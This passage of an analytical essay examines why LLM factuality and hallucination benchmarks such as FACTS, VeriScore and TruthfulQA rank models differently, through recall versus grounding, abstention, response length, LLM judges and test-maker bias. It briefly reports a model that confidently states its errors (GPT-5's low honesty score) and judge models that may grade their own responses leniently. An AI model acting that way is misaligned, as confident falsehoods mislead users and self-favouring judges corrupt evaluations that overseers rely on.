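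Two tests can rank models similarly when they require similar abilities. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) had 14 models write Chinese descriptions of people and things and, in a separate test, mark the hallucinated words in Chinese text. Models that wrote more accurate descriptions also tended to be better at finding the errors, with a rank correlation of 0.74. The paper suggests this is because both tasks draw on the model's memory for facts. If so, we can infer little from the result about checking a text against a supplied document.

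Several studies of AI benchmarks in general have found a common factor, a single underlying quantity that accounts for much of the variation in scores. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), one factor explained 75% of the variance in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks. Those benchmarks were standard tests of intelligence and practical ability, not factuality. *Safetywashing* (2024) examined two of the older hallucination tests, TruthfulQA and HaluEval, and concluded that performance on them improves with general capability. The correlation between TruthfulQA scores and general capability ranged from 0.33 to 0.75, depending on the scoring rule and the type of model.

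By contrast, *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (2026) fitted three factors to individual questions from six benchmarks and found that TruthfulQA depended mostly on a factor of its own, which the paper calls "misconception resistance". This factor may be a real trait that general capability doesn't capture. But TruthfulQA was the only one of the six benchmarks built around popular misconceptions, so the factor could equally reflect something peculiar to its questions.

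One study finds a strong common factor, while the FACTS tests barely agree. One likely reason is the range of models. The FACTS comparison covers 15 commercial models, most of them close to the best available at the time. The other study's 156 models probably include much weaker ones, and almost any test will rank a tiny model below a leading one. *VERISCORE* shows the same pattern on a smaller scale, since the smallest Gemma model came last in every domain while the order of the others changed. A real common factor can therefore be of little help in choosing between two leading models.

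A high correlation between benchmarks also needs careful interpretation, because it may come from a shared design. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks to see whether tests of the same concept rank models alike. They grouped the benchmarks by format and by concept, such as knowledge, reasoning or bias. Tests of knowledge agreed with tests of reasoning about as closely as tests of either concept agreed among themselves. Shared design features often mattered more than the concept the benchmarks were meant to measure. When Desai and colleagues divided the benchmarks by format into only two groups, those graded by an LLM judge and all others, sharing a format predicted similar rankings and sharing a concept no longer did.

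Two hallucination benchmarks could rank models alike because both reward general ability or both use an LLM judge, rather than because both measure factuality. All four FACTS tests use LLM judges. Given Desai and colleagues' findings, sharing this method should have made the tests' rankings more alike, so their low correlations are harder to attribute to format.

### Remembering, reading and searching

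The simplest explanation for the disagreement is that the tests require different abilities. *Empty shelves or lost keys?* (Calderon and Yona, 2026) reports that the leading models have stored nearly all the tested facts but often can't recall them when asked. A document in the prompt or a successful search removes that difficulty, so a model that is bad at recalling facts may still be good at using a text that contains them.

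Most of the smaller models in the FACTS results rank lower on recall than on grounding or search. GPT-5 mini is 14th on recall and 7th on both grounding and search. Grok 4 Fast is last on recall but 8th on search, and Gemini 2.5 Flash is seven places higher on grounding than on recall. o4 mini is an exception because its worst rank is on grounding.

Ability alone doesn't explain o3's failures on the grounding test, however, since o3 can recall facts and use search results, which also requires reading. The test also requires models to use only the document, and o3 may be adding material from memory or inferring more than the judges allow. This is a guess, because Cheng and colleagues don't break down its failures.

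### Willingness to abstain

Models that often decline to answer from memory also tend to decline often when they can use a search engine. Across the 15 models, the rank correlation between the recall and search tests is 0.79 for the rate of declining, compared with 0.23 for accuracy. The four Claude models each declined more than 10% of the questions on both tests, while o3 declined fewer than 8% on both.

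This explains much of the disagreement between leaderboards that treat abstention differently. Even on the same AA-Omniscience questions, Artificial Analysis lists Claude Fable 5.2 first by net score and Gemini 4 Carbon first by hallucination rate.

*From Values to Benchmarks* (2026), an evaluation of models for the Dutch government, found a similar split between tests of factuality and honesty. GPT-5 had the best factuality score, 0.76, and the worst honesty score, 0.14. The older GPT-4o scored 0.43 on honesty. The evaluation warns that a model like GPT-5 may be more hazardous in government than one with modest scores on both, because it states its errors confidently.

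But abstention can't explain why the FACTS recall and search tests rank models differently. If it did, a measure that gives some credit for abstaining should bring the rankings closer together. Instead, the correlation between them hardly changes with F1, at 0.26, and drops to −0.03 with accuracy on attempted questions. How often a model declined recall questions also had almost no correlation with how well it did on the grounding test (−0.06).

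### Length, judges and home advantage

A longer answer can include more useful facts but also more errors, so benchmarks that weigh these differently will favour different models. FACTS reports the two parts of its image score separately. Gemini 3 Pro covered the essential facts in 68.4% of its responses and avoided contradictions in 57.3%, compared with 58.8% and 65.1% for GPT-5 mini. Across all 15 models, the two parts have a rank correlation of only 0.48, even though both are measured on the same responses to the same questions. FACTS describes Gemini models as leaning towards coverage and GPT models towards precision. It doesn't report response lengths, so length is only a plausible cause of this difference.

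*Only Say What You Know* (2026) describes a version of VeriScore in which *K*, the number of supported claims that earns full marks for recall, is the median across all the models in the comparison. A model that gives short, direct answers therefore loses points when the other models write at length, even if the question needed only a sentence. Adding a few models that write long answers to the comparison could change the ranking of those already in it.

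Judge error can explain differences in ranking only if the judge is harsher on some models than on others. If a judge wrongly fails 20% of every model's good responses, all the scores fall, but the order stays roughly the same. Uneven harshness may well affect FACTS Grounding, as o3's unusually low score suggests, but without human labels for each model's responses, nobody can tell how many places o3 lost as a result. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), a paper by Vectara's own researchers, introduced a second leaderboard, based on a judge called FaithJudge, to make the results more reliable.

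Google built the FACTS tests, and a Google model ranks first on each of them. The tests may favor Google's models, particularly on grounding, where Gemini 2.5 Flash is one of the two judges and so grades its own responses. The benefit to Flash is probably small. The original judges gave their own responses a bonus of about 3 points, and if one of the two judges did the same, it would add 1.5 points to the score. But without those 1.5 points, Flash would fall from second place to fourth.

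The design of the search test puts Gemini models at a disadvantage. Cheng and colleagues left out every question that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching, so Flash can't score from memory, while its competitors sometimes can. In two of the four groups, which contain 596 of the 1,884 questions, they also kept only questions that a Gemini model had failed even with search. Older Gemini models were bound to do worse on these questions than on a neutral set, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash came 13th and 15th.

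Flash's second place on grounding and last place on search, the most striking contrast in the results, is therefore partly due to how Google made the tests. I would put more weight on o3's results. OpenAI, which makes o3, supplied the other grounding judge and had no part in filtering the search questions, and o3 still came fourth on one test and fourteenth on the other.
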